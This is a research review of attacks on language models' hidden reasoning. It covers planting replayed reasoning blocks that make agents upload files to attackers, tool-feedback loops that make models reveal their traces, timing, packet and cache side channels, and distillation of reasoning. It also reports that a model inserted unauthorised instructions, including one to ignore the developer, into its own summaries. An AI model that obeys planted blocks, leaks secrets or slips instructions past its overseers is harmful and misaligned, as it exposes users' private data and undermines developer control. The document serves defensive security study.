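A block can also contain harmful information that the model left out of its answer. Panfilov and colleagues asked Opus 4.8 to think about why certain cars are easy to steal, but to output only advice for carmakers. The answer was harmless, but the decoded trace described the weaknesses that thieves exploit. This is a single example about a well-known problem, but it shows that a filter on answers can't catch what an attacker later recovers from the reasoning.

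Other attacks use blocks to insert text into a session instead of extracting it. An attacker can't forge a trace without the provider's key, but they can give a model an instruction, let it reason about following it, and save the resulting block. The block's tag is valid because the provider's server made it. If someone else's session later includes the block, the model treats the instruction as a conclusion it has already reached.

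The researchers had o4-mini reason about always backing up PowerPoint files to an attacker's web address. They then moved that block of reasoning into a new session with GPT-5.6 Sol and asked for a script that would add a closing slide to a presentation. Sol's script added the slide and uploaded the presentation to the attacker's address.

In a second test, they hid a block produced by Haiku 4.5 near the end of a long, published research run. When they resumed the run with Opus 4.7, the model followed the block's instructions to keep a log of its research methods and upload it after every change. Nothing in the visible part of these sessions would have looked wrong, whereas ordinary prompt injection leaves text that a person or a filter could find.

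The paper gives no success rate for planted blocks, and the attack works only if the victim continues someone else's session. Researchers do this to avoid repeating expensive work. The clinic has little reason to, but it would face a similar risk if its website let callers insert blocks into a request.

### The fixes, and a way around one of them

All three providers acknowledged the report, and by August the attacks no longer worked. According to the Snyk summary, the providers mostly tightened the checks on blocks, for example by including session information so that a block is valid only in its own conversation and for the model that produced it. Green had in effect recommended this technique, called binding, in May.

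The fixes can't undo earlier leaks. Nobody knows whether other people decoded public logs while the method worked, so the researchers advise users to treat any secret in a shared session as stolen. A developer can replace an API key, but if the log contained Ana's diagnosis, the clinic could only delete the file and tell her.

The security company Xint found that same month that OpenAI's fix also had a gap. Xint published the flaw on 26 October, three days after OpenAI corrected it. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the flaw involved compaction, an OpenAI feature that compresses a long conversation into a shorter stand-in. The developer receives this stand-in as an encrypted item, much like a reasoning block.

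OpenAI's August fix stopped one model from reading another's reasoning blocks, but it did not cover reasoning that had been compacted. Xint generated reasoning with GPT-5.6 Sol and had the same model compact it, which the fix allowed. Xint then gave the encrypted result to GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, two older models, and asked them to repeat their input word for word.

Xint said this worked at every level of reasoning effort it tested, and OpenAI paid it a $6,000 bounty. The magazine's report doesn't include a measure of how complete the recovered text was, which matters because compaction is supposed to shorten text. OpenAI hasn't publicly described its fix.

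Compaction summaries can also contain instructions that nobody authorised. OpenAI said in September that an unreleased model had occasionally written such instructions into its own summaries during training, including one to ignore the developer's messages. A developer would find these as hard to spot as instructions in a block that an outsider had planted.

### Examples that lead a model to show its reasoning

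Binding an encrypted block to its conversation doesn't help if the model can be prompted to repeat its reasoning in that conversation. Lu, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*, tried this in June with a method that needs no encrypted blocks. Their request begins with three solved problems formatted like computer code, each with a reasoning trace written by a model that the attacker runs. The target model tends to follow the pattern when it answers the real question, and writes out reasoning in its visible answer.

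With plain examples, the visible text overlapped little with the hidden trace. Formatting the examples like code roughly tripled the overlap. Lu and colleagues suspect that models learn to hide reasoning mainly in ordinary conversation, and that code makes them treat the task as completing a file. Their results fit this explanation but don't prove it.

A model that writes reasoning in its answer may simply be making up a new explanation. To find out, the researchers used open-weight models, whose hidden traces they could record. They judged the attack by four criteria:

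- whether the response had separate reasoning and answer parts
- whether the visible reasoning matched the hidden trace from the same run
- whether the model still reasoned and answered as it would have without the attack
- whether the visible reasoning was useful for training another model, which it was

The table covers the two criteria that concern matching. It uses ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The "normal trace" is what the model wrote in a separate run without the attack.

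| Model | Visible text and hidden trace, same run | Visible text and normal trace | Hidden trace and normal trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, simple request to repeat | 0.141 | 0.169 | 0.397 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.618 | 0.322 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.640 | 0.292 | 0.328 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.621 | 0.158 | 0.208 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.188 | 0.088 | 0.248 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.255 | 0.222 | 0.370 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.618 | 0.355 | 0.421 |

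The scores in the middle column could never be close to 1, because a model reasons somewhat differently each time. Even when the researchers just asked the model to repeat its reasoning, Qwen3-14B's hidden trace scored only 0.397 against its normal trace, so 0.322 is fairly high by comparison.

Qwen3.6-27B's visible text matched the hidden trace from the same run as closely as Qwen3-14B's did, although Lu and colleagues call Qwen3.6-27B "essentially immune" because its visible text barely resembled its normal trace. The attack seems to have changed how the model reasoned and then exposed that reasoning. The exposed text would be less useful for studying the model's usual reasoning, but the clinic would still have a privacy problem, since a trace can mention Ana's epilepsy however unusual its style.

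Even a score of 0.64 is far from a word-for-word copy. Providers' terms restrict this kind of extraction, so the researchers didn't test closed models. The results therefore don't show whether the method would work on a hosted model with stronger protection.

### Extraction between tool calls

In August, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EchoCoT*, set a much stricter test. They count an extraction as successful only if it passes two checks. The first is on length:

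length error = | tokens in the copy ÷ tokens in the hidden trace − 1 |

This must be no more than 0.10, and at least 90% of the hidden trace's tokens must reappear in exactly matching passages. When Qu and colleagues applied this test to the method from *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*, the method succeeded on at most 1.9% of questions for each of three open models.

Their own attack relies on a model's reasoning staying in context between tool calls. The attacker provides a notepad tool and asks the model to solve a problem and save its reasoning there. The model usually saves a tidy, shortened version. The tool then returns a message that the entry is incomplete and must be a full copy. The model tries again with its original reasoning still in context, and the attacker can read whatever it sends to the tool.

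The provider unintentionally helps the attacker by reporting the number of reasoning tokens, which shows how much is still missing from the copy. If the provider also supplies a summary of the reasoning, it gives a rough idea of what the copy should contain. Qu and colleagues had another model use these signals on 540 practice questions to find the replies that worked best against each target. They then used those replies unchanged on 360 new questions.

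| Target model | Success with 10% tolerance | Success with 1% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.4% | 46.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.9% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 30.8% | 22.8% |

In one case, DeepSeek's hidden trace had 21,106 tokens and the copy had 21,109. They differed only in the notation for mathematical symbols on three lines. Traces of more than 16,000 tokens were harder to extract, and the success rate for DeepSeek was 32%. No attempt succeeded at the first tool call, before the tool had rejected anything. Most failed attempts produced copies that were too short, but none of these short copies was a refusal.

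The researchers also deleted the trace from the context after the first tool call, and the success rate fell to zero for all three models. This is strong evidence that the models had been copying their reasoning rather than working it out again. Deleting the trace isn't a practical defence, because models need that reasoning to finish tasks with several tool calls. Withholding the token count cut the average success rate from 46.0% to 14.7%, but the rate rose back to 30.3% when the attacker estimated the count from the total usage on the bill and searched for new replies.

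### Weaker evidence on closed models

Qu and colleagues also attacked three Gemini models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Claude Opus 4.6, using more forceful replies. They had no hidden traces to compare the copies with, so they judged the copies by the same reported lengths and summaries that had guided the attack. Depending on the model, between 9.5% and 36.5% of the copies were within 10% of the reported length.

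These figures are hard to interpret. The attack makes several copies and keeps the one whose length is closest to the target, so a close match is partly a result of that selection. But the researchers also had to count tokens with a different tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), which could make a perfect copy look too long or too short. That may be why most of the Claude copies were between 10% and 30% off.

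The summaries provide some evidence that the copies are accurate. Copies of roughly the right length supported between 85% and 99% of the claims in the provider's summary, but a newly written solution to the same maths problem would support many of those claims too. Copies from the two Claude models also contained most of the summaries' wording, which is better evidence of copying. For one Gemini model, the overlap in wording was low. Some of these copies are probably close to the real traces, but the tests can't show how many.

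The attack also got o4-mini to output text that matched a publicly reported system prompt for its API. Matthew Green claimed that GPT-5 models and Claude have no system prompt when developers call them directly, but his claim didn't cover o4-mini. Qu and colleagues reported their findings to Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, but the paper doesn't mention any fixes.

In September, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) used a similar tool for a different purpose in *Capable yet Parsimonious*. They turned off the models' hidden reasoning, or set it to the lowest level for GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't let developers turn it off. They then required the models to begin by writing their reasoning into the tool. The models had little or no hidden reasoning to copy, so they had to think where the researchers could read it.

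The researchers warn that such text could be a justification the model makes up after reaching an answer, so they tested whether writing it improved the answers. On 80 competition maths problems, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 25.0% without reasoning, 91.3% with the tool and 97.5% with its normal hidden reasoning. Writing the text therefore produced most of the improvement that hidden reasoning does on these problems. The gain was smaller for Opus 4.8 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. Its score rose from 24% to 27% with the tool and to 33% with hidden reasoning.

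Luo and colleagues treat the text as a stand-in for the models' hidden reasoning, partly because the two were similar in open models. That seems reasonable for studying how a model solves problems. But the text doesn't show that Sol would have written the same things in private, and it can't be used to recover a secret from an earlier trace.

The outside service that sends the clinic's text reminders could use EchoCoT on the clinic's assistant, because it receives the assistant's tool calls and writes the responses. It could reject a call as incomplete and ask for the reasoning behind it. Ana's brother couldn't do this, because a caller can't supply a tool or write its replies. Qu and colleagues didn't test the attack on private data, but it needs only a trace still in the context and a tool the attacker controls. Binding wouldn't prevent this, because the reasoning block never leaves its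 own conversation.

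## What can be learned from length, timing and shared caches?

An outsider who can't read a trace can still measure how long the model took to write it. If the clinic's assistant takes noticeably longer when a patient has epilepsy, Ana's brother can detect the difference by timing its responses.

### One secret bit at a time

In *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*, Matthew Green describes testing a deliberate version of this in May, alongside his replay tests. He put a secret in an application's instructions, told the model never to reveal it, and checked that it wouldn't. He then asked the model to do a trivial calculation in its reasoning if one bit of the secret was 0, and a long checksum if it was 1. The visible answer was the same in both cases, so the model followed its instructions but still gave the bit away.

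The secret was one byte. Green ran 80 trials, ten for each of the byte's eight bits, and sorted them by whether the reasoning was short or long. The difference appears in the size of the encrypted block, the number of reasoning tokens that OpenAI reports, and the time before the model responds. Normally only developers can see the first two, but anyone with a chat window can measure the response time.

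Green published charts of the trials rather than an error rate. Some readings will be wrong in practice, because a model can ramble over an easy task or a busy server can delay a quick answer. Suppose that each reading is wrong 10% of the time. Reading each bit once would then give the whole byte correctly only 43% of the time. If the attacker instead takes nine readings per bit and goes with the majority, a bit comes out wrong only when at least five readings are wrong:

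P(wrong bit) = Σ C(9, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁹⁻ᵏ, for k = 5 to 9, ≈ 0.0009

Here k is the number of wrong readings, and C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k readings out of nine. The result is about 0.09%. Reading a byte takes 8 × 9 = 72 queries, and the chance that at least one bit is wrong is about 0.7%.

An eight-character password would take 576 queries to recover at this rate, and the clinic might well notice that many. Finding out whether Ana's notes mention epilepsy would take only nine, because the answer is a single bit.

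The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, so one wrong reading doesn't make the next more likely to be wrong. A busy server could break this assumption by slowing down nine readings in a row, although an attacker can spread the readings out to avoid this. Repetition can't fix an error that the model makes every time, such as always misreading the third bit. If the model made such errors on 1% of bits, about 8% of bytes would be wrong however often the attacker asked.

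Green also chose conditions that suited the attack, since he wrote both the instructions and the calculations. He recovered secrets he had placed in applications, but didn't try the public ChatGPT or Claude websites.

### Why better encryption doesn't help

The providers' fixes for replay stop a block from working in another conversation, but they don't change how long the model reasoned. A stronger cipher wouldn't either, because the server encrypts the trace only after the model has finished reasoning. If a provider padded every block to the same size, the token count would still differ. If it also hid the count, the response time would still differ, because the model did more work for a 1 than for a 0.

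Green's best suggestion is for models to decide whether a request is acceptable before they reason about it. But, as he recognizes, that decision often takes reasoning too. If the assistant considers Ana's epilepsy while deciding whether to discuss it, how long it reasons may depend on the diagnosis.

### Guessing the topic of an encrypted conversation

Green's attacker has to send messages, but someone who can watch a network connection, such as an internet provider or another person on the same Wi-Fi, can learn about a chat just by recording traffic. Most chat services send each piece of an answer as the model writes it. TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic, hides the content of each piece but not its size or when it was sent. In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues used packet sizes to work out the length of each token, then used those lengths to reconstruct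 parts of answers.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tried to recognise a topic instead. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 hosted models, mixed in with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They recorded only the packet sizes and the time between packets, trained classifiers on these, and tested them on 20 versions of the question held back from training.

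They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, with recall, the share of conversations about the topic that get flagged. A perfect score is 100%, and guessing would score about 50%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%, usually using packet sizes alone. The paper's text gives 98% as the threshold for these 17, but only 12 of the scores in its table are above that.

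McDonald and Bar Or also estimate what would happen if there were 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. For the same 17 models, they project that an eavesdropper could catch 20% of the target conversations without a single false alarm. They warn that this is an extrapolation, and the sample is too small to support it. A classifier that wrongly flags one unrelated question in 10,000 could easily make no mistakes on a test with fewer than 12,000 of them. In the projected scenario, if it caught 20% of the target conversations, it would raise five false alarms for every correct one.

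OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or never replied. According to Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), the company's announcement of the research, OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text of varying length to each streamed piece, and Mistral does something similar. McDonald and Bar Or measured this defence on Microsoft's service and simulated two others on OpenAI's. All three tests used GPT-4o mini:

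| Defence | Score before | Score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger packets |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Adding fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

GPT-4o mini was unusually hard to protect, but sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the other models tested.

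Microsoft no longer considers the attack on its service a practical risk, even though the attack scored 92.9%. That view seems fair if the eavesdropper is searching a whole country's traffic. For the models that scored between 89% and 94% in the main test, an eavesdropper trying to catch a tenth of the target conversations would have been right at most 2.3% of the time under the 10,000-to-one projection. Microsoft's view is less reassuring if someone is already watching Ana's connection and wants to know whether her last question was about epilepsy.

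Later work confirms that unprotected traffic leaks. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) identified, with 76.7% accuracy, which of six kinds of prompt a user had sent. Guessing would give about 17%. They also recorded the traffic of teams of agents working on ten kinds of task, including clinical reasoning and contract analysis, and identified the kind of task with up to 90.7% accuracy. The attack still worked when they could see only one agent's traffic. However, they ran all the models themselves, so the results don't show how well providers' padding works. They also used only ten examples of each kind of prompt, and real questions vary far more.

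Padding doesn't hide timing, which can also reveal information. Many services speed up generation with speculative decoding, where a method that needs little compute guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them. Correct guesses arrive together, so the pattern of arrivals depends on the text. *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, a round-up on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, quotes a study that used such patterns to identify which of 50 prompts a user had sent. Accuracy was between 77.6% and 100% when the models' output varied little. With more random output, it fell to 24% for one method but stayed at 99.6% for another.

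### Has someone else already sent this text?

Providers also save work by *prompt caching*. When a new prompt begins with the same text as a recent one, the server reuses its earlier calculations for the shared part, and the first token of the answer arrives sooner. If customers share a cache, a fast response can mean that another customer recently sent the same opening text.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for this in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another then sent a prompt with the same first 95%. They compared response times for these second prompts with those for entirely new prompts, taking 250 measurements of each kind. They required a difference that chance would produce less than once in 100 million tests.

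They found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared caches between unrelated customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, but it did this only for an embedding model. For GPT-4o mini, it shared caches only within an organisation, as its documentation stated. At least five providers made changes after hearing of the results, such as separating organisations' caches or updating their documentation.

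This channel is better for confirming a guess than for reading unknown text. A prompt has to match the cached one from the first word, so a stranger checking whether the clinic had sent a note about Ana's epilepsy would have to reproduce everything before the note. Gu and colleagues couldn't extract a prompt one token at a time, partly because repeating a test doesn't help. The attacker's first test puts the guessed text into the cache, so every later test is fast whether or not anyone else sent it.

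### Relays reopen the channel

Later tests suggest that providers have mostly closed this channel for customers who connect directly. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no cache sharing between accounts. Fireworks was one of the seven providers in the earlier audit.

The result changed when Fahey connected through OpenRouter, a relay that normally forwards requests under its own account with each provider, so the provider treats all OpenRouter customers as one customer. Prompts from one of his OpenRouter accounts produced cache hits for another at all three providers, although only in 4.8% of OpenAI requests. The sharing stopped when each account supplied its own provider key.

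Fahey often didn't need to measure timing, because some providers report how many input tokens came from the cache. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses this number in a simple test of whether two customers share a cache. Customer A sends a prompt, customer B sends the same prompt, A repeats it, and B sends an unrelated one. If the reported counts are 0, 1,408, 1,408 and 0, B has read from a cache that A filled.

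In August, the researchers set out to run this test on 28 of OpenRouter's most popular model listings. Twelve shared a cache between customers on at least one route, one didn't on the route tested, and the other 15 either gave inconclusive results or weren't tested. Five open-source relay programs that companies can run themselves also shared caches between customers by default.

Sun and colleagues also found a way around the problem with repeated readings. They identified the cache entries the attacker had created by comparing the victim's prompt with a close copy that only the attacker had sent. On one live service, this method recovered eight words in a row. The researchers had planted the text themselves and chosen each word from a list of four, which made the task much easier than reading a stranger's prompt. But the full instructions of common coding agents are public and long enough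 to trigger caching, so they give an attacker the opening text the attack needs.

The clinic could have this problem even without a relay. All its callers reach the provider through the developer's account, so Ana and her brother share a cache even if the provider keeps a separate one for each account.

### Slowing down cached answers

Gu and colleagues suggested delaying cached responses so they look like new ones. Customers would lose the extra speed, but the provider would still save computing time. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) shows why this fails on common serving software. When the server skips some work, every request waiting in the queue moves forward. On one idle test server, a cache hit of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

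An attacker can therefore send a group of tiny requests before and after a guess, and time those instead. Sun and Xiao scored the attack as the rate at which the attacker answers "cached" when the text is in the cache, minus the rate when it isn't. A perfect attack scores 1 and random guessing scores 0. With recorded real traffic at up to half of one server's capacity, a single attempt scored at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. Lowering the score to 0.1 required random delays averaging 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response, even on an idle server. The attack is harder on a large service, because other requests can interrupt the group and a single guess may reach a server that doesn't hold the text.

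Sun and Xiao also prove, more generally, that if customers get any noticeable benefit from text that other customers have sent, that benefit reveals something about the text. A provider can keep the savings for itself or give each customer a separate cache, but it can't pass on the benefit of sharing without leaking some information.

### What the other defences cost

Separating caches by account closes the channel between accounts, but estimates differ on how much of caching's benefit is lost. Gu and colleagues expect little loss because different users rarely send long prompts with the same beginning. *CachePrune* (2026) describes the loss as drastic. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which 9% to 60% of requests from the same user shared a beginning, while reuse between users reached 30%.

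The cost probably depends on how much public text the prompts contain. Sun and colleagues modelled a cache in which customers share an agent's public instructions but nothing after them, and the total cost rose by only 1.7% to 2.5%. The clinic's developer could do the same for its callers if the provider allowed a separate cache for each caller.

**Rounding or hiding token counts** makes bills harder to check. If a provider rounded reasoning up to the next thousand tokens, a customer who used 200 would either pay for 800 extra tokens or have to trust a bill that didn't match the report. An attacker like Green could get around the rounding by making the longer calculation even longer. Hiding the number of cached tokens has a similar problem, because OpenAI charges 90% less for them on its GPT-5 models and the price would reveal the number.

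**Equal response times** would hide how long a model reasons, but every answer would have to take as long as the slowest one. If simple bookings take five seconds and difficult ones take a minute, everyone would wait a minute. A strict limit on reasoning would shorten the wait, but the assistant would do worse on difficult requests.

**Sending the whole answer at once** hides the timing of its individual pieces, but not its total size or the total time it takes. Callers would have to wait for the complete answer, which hardly matters for two sentences about an appointment. The clinic's developer can make this change without waiting for the provider.

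**Keeping the secret out of the context** is the only one of these measures that fully protects the staff password from Green's attack. A model can't reason for longer about a password it has never received, or about a phone number that the software has replaced with a reference. If Ana's record gives the assistant only the length of her appointment, her brother could still learn from the delay that she needs forty minutes, but he couldn't recover the word "epilepsy".

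This doesn't help when the sensitive information is in the caller's own question. If Ana asks whether she can take her epilepsy medication before a scan, the model has to read the question to answer it. Her privacy on the network then depends on how the clinic and the provider send the reply.

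## Does hiding the reasoning stop others from copying the model?

A company that competes with the clinic's provider wants thousands of reasoning traces that show how a strong model solves problems, so that it can train its own model on them. Training a "student" model on examples produced by a "teacher" model is called distillation. Providers hide traces partly to prevent it, but they still sell the answers and often show a summary of the reasoning. The protection therefore depends on how much a student can learn from the answers and summaries.

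### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

A student learns from an example by predicting each token from the ones before it. Training adjusts the student to reduce this error:

error = − Σ log p(tokenᵢ | question, earlier tokens)

Here p is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote, and the sum covers every token in the example.

An example from *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) shows the difference between training a student model on answers and training it on reasoning traces. The question asks which number k makes ka + b parallel to a − 3b, where a = (1, 2) and b = (−3, 2). The answer is −1/3. A student that can't solve such problems learns little from that answer except that it goes with this question. A trace shows how to calculate the two vectors, (k − 3, 2k + 2) and (10, −4), use the fact that parallel vectors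 have proportional components, and solve the resulting equation. The student can predict each step fairly easily from the previous one, and the same steps work for other vectors.

Real traces also contain dead ends and backtracking. These may not help student models much, because some did better with reconstructed traces that went straight to the solution.

However, "answer" in this research can mean either the final result alone or the whole visible response, including any working. GPT-5.4 mini's visible answer to the vector question included the full working, so hiding the reasoning trace would not hide that working.

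### Training on bare results

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) measured what happens when the answers also omit the working. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, answered 10,000 prompts on maths, programming and general tasks. The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model from the same family. One copy of the student trained on the full answers, as the baseline, and another trained on only the final results.

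On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the baseline student scored 67.8% and the second student scored 31.4%. The second student was slightly better than the baseline at programming. A program is already a step-by-step solution, and the defence removed only its explanatory comments.

The maths result is weaker evidence for hiding traces than it looks. Jiang ran the teacher with its separate reasoning switched off, so the experiment removed working that a provider would normally show to customers, few of whom would pay for a maths assistant that gave only final answers.

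The student may also have learned very little maths from the teacher. Zhang and colleagues measured the same student model at 71.2% on the same problems before any extra training, which is higher than Jiang's baseline, although the two test procedures may differ. The fall to 31.4% probably happened at least partly because a capable model learned to answer without working through the problems. An attacker could avoid that by not training on final answers alone.

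### Rebuilding a trace from what is visible

An attacker can also fill in the missing reasoning. Zhang and colleagues do this with a method called Trace Inversion:

1. The attacker puts 10,000 public questions to a surrogate, an open model whose traces anyone can read. It can be much weaker than the target.
2. Another model condenses each trace into a summary that resembles the target's summaries.
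3. The attacker trains an inversion model to reverse this step, so that it writes a full trace when given a question, an answer and a summary.
4. The attacker collects answers and summaries from the target on 10,000 new questions, and the inversion model writes a trace for each.
5. The student trains on these traces, each followed by the target's answer.

The researchers checked the rebuilt traces on DeepSeek's R1, whose real traces are public. Traces rebuilt with a surrogate of only 1.5 billion parameters averaged 4,972 tokens, against 6,131 for the real ones, and scored 53 out of 100 for word overlap with them. Without summaries the score was 49, so withholding summaries would have lowered it only slightly.

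The traces an inversion model produces are plausible inventions, so they are useful for training another model but don't reliably expose private information. The inversion model could write a sensible account of why a clinic offered a forty-minute slot, but it couldn't recover Ana's epilepsy unless the answer or the summary revealed it.

With GPT-5.4 mini as the teacher, a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct student scored 31.6% on JEEBench, a set of hard physics, chemistry and maths problems. The baseline student, trained on the weak surrogate's own traces, scored 19.7%. This is the more useful of the paper's two main comparisons because it suggests the student learned from GPT-5.4 mini and not just from the surrogate.

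The other comparison has a much larger gap. A Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct student scored 52.4% on MATH-500 after training with rebuilt traces and 16.4% after training with only GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers. But the surrogate was the full R1, a strong reasoning model, so some of the benefit may have come from R1. Training on short answers can also lower a student's score. The Qwen student fell from 71.2% to 61.0% after training on R1's answers, and a similar effect may have lowered Llama's 16.4% baseline.

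### Copying what an agent does

An agent's actions are valuable in themselves, and the developer's software has access to all of them. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained student models on a teacher model's actions and left the space for reasoning empty. During training, a penalty kept the students close to their original behaviour on text they had written themselves, which limited how much they changed in other ways. When the researchers switched reasoning back on, the students reasoned in their own style but acted more like the teacher.

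They also tried placing short summaries of the teacher's reasoning after the empty space. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. AppWorld has tasks in simulated everyday apps, and SWE-bench Verified has faults in real software.

| Teacher | Student | Test | Before | Actions only | With summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3-4B | AppWorld | 7% | 18% | 35% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3-32B | AppWorld | 12% | 25% | |
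| GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3-4B | AppWorld | 7% | | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3-4B | SWE-bench Verified | 3% | | 28% |

The figures compare trained students with the untrained student, so they measure how much a student can improve without the hidden trace, but not how much more it would improve with it. Adding the summaries raised the smaller student's score by 17 points, a larger gain than the actions had produced.

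### What further training changes

A company that copied a model through distillation would probably then train the copy with reinforcement learning, in which the copy attempts problems many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that earlier tests of defences left this stage out.

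Reinforcement learning works only if the student sometimes gets a problem right, since otherwise there is nothing to reward. If a student solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose p is 0.1%. A batch of 64 attempts will then contain at least one correct answer about 6% of the time. If distillation raises p to 2%, that becomes 73%. The student still fails 98% of the time, but most batches now contain a correct answer that reinforcement learning can reward, so rough traces may be good enough to get that training started.

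To test this, Javaheri and colleagues used a version of Qwen2.5-14B as the teacher and Llama-3.2-3B as the student. One student trained on the teacher's full traces. Another trained on traces that a weak 3-billion-parameter model, not specially trained for the task, had expanded from summaries and answers. The second student did worse after distillation, but the gap almost disappeared after reinforcement learning. Both did better than a student trained only with reinforcement learning.

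The researchers repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers, obtaining the real traces through a variant of the replay attack that Panfilov and colleagues had described in August. The students again performed about equally well. The researchers also used Gemini Flash 3.6 as a teacher, but they had no real traces to compare because Google had already blocked the replay attack.

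The students that went through both stages had at most 3 billion parameters. A student that small may reach its limit after reinforcement learning whichever traces it started with, which would hide an advantage that a larger student could use. All the tasks were maths, and the main comparison leaves out GSM8K, an easier set of maths problems on which students trained on expanded summaries sometimes forgot more.

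An internal OpenAI study suggests that such an advantage exists. In the study, described in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026), each run started from the same pretrained student. The baseline student learned from what users normally see, which is the teacher's final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions. The other student had access to the exact traces. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the teacher's examples came from programming and defensive cybersecurity.

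After the first stage of training, the student with exact traces usually did better than the baseline student. After further training, it stayed ahead only with the largest amount of computing OpenAI tested, and fell behind with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes a slightly broader advantage, which persisted at "higher inference budgets", meaning when the student could do more computing on each task.

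OpenAI concludes that protecting traces may limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it also reported the result that counts against it. The exception at the highest computing level matters because someone who wanted a model for serious attacks would probably pay for the extra computing. Hiding the trace while showing a good summary seems to give a provider much less protection against ordinary competition in maths or everyday agent work.

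### Altering the text that customers receive

Providers could instead show text that is useful to read but bad for training a copy. The simplest way is to have another model rewrite the text. Jiang tested three strengths of rewriting on the teacher model's answers. At the strongest setting, the student model scored 69.4% in maths, slightly more than when trained on the original answers. Rewriting that keeps an answer useful also keeps the steps the student learns from.

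**Poisoning** means deliberately adding errors to the teacher's responses. Jiang replaced up to 30% of them with convincing wrong ones. The student's maths and programming scores changed by only about 3%, while its score for general conversation fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10. A provider that did this to everyone would answer three in ten honest requests wrongly. If the clinic's assistant handled 1,000 messages a day, 300 replies could give patients the wrong time or price.

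*Antidistillation sampling*, a subtler form of protection, changes the word choices of the model being copied (the teacher) in a way that should harm any model trained on them (the student). Javaheri and colleagues tested it at three settings, with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher and a student a third of that size. The settings cut the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%.

The defence worked when the researchers tested the student straight after distillation. But after reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder settings nearly matched one that had learned from clean text, and did better than one that had never used the teacher. The harshest setting did lasting damage to the student, but the teacher lost 86% of its performance, which left little worth copying. Even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial service.

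A **watermark** is a slight preference for certain words that the provider's software gives the model. Readers won't notice it, but a statistical test can detect it in enough text. If a student model picks up the same preference, that might provide evidence of copying, though the watermark doesn't prevent it. Jiang suggests watermarks as a more promising direction. Javaheri and colleagues are sceptical because rephrasing often removes such patterns, and an attacker who expands summaries into traces is already rephrasing the text. Neither paper tests a watermark against distillation.

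Refusing whole subjects is more effective but applies to fewer cases. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refuses cybersecurity requests, which, according to Javaheri and colleagues, reportedly defeated a rival's attempt to copy those skills. The refusal also blocks honest security researchers. In most subjects, a student's request for a proof looks the same as one from a company collecting training data, so providers have to look for patterns across many requests and accounts.

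### The campaigns that providers report

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other answers, replies that avoid censored topics |
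| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning in agents, tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. Much like Trace Inversion, this produces a new explanation rather than the hidden trace. Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct the real traces. But MiniMax alone accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges, and hiding the reasoning would have done little to stop it because the skills it sought are largely visible in an agent's actions.

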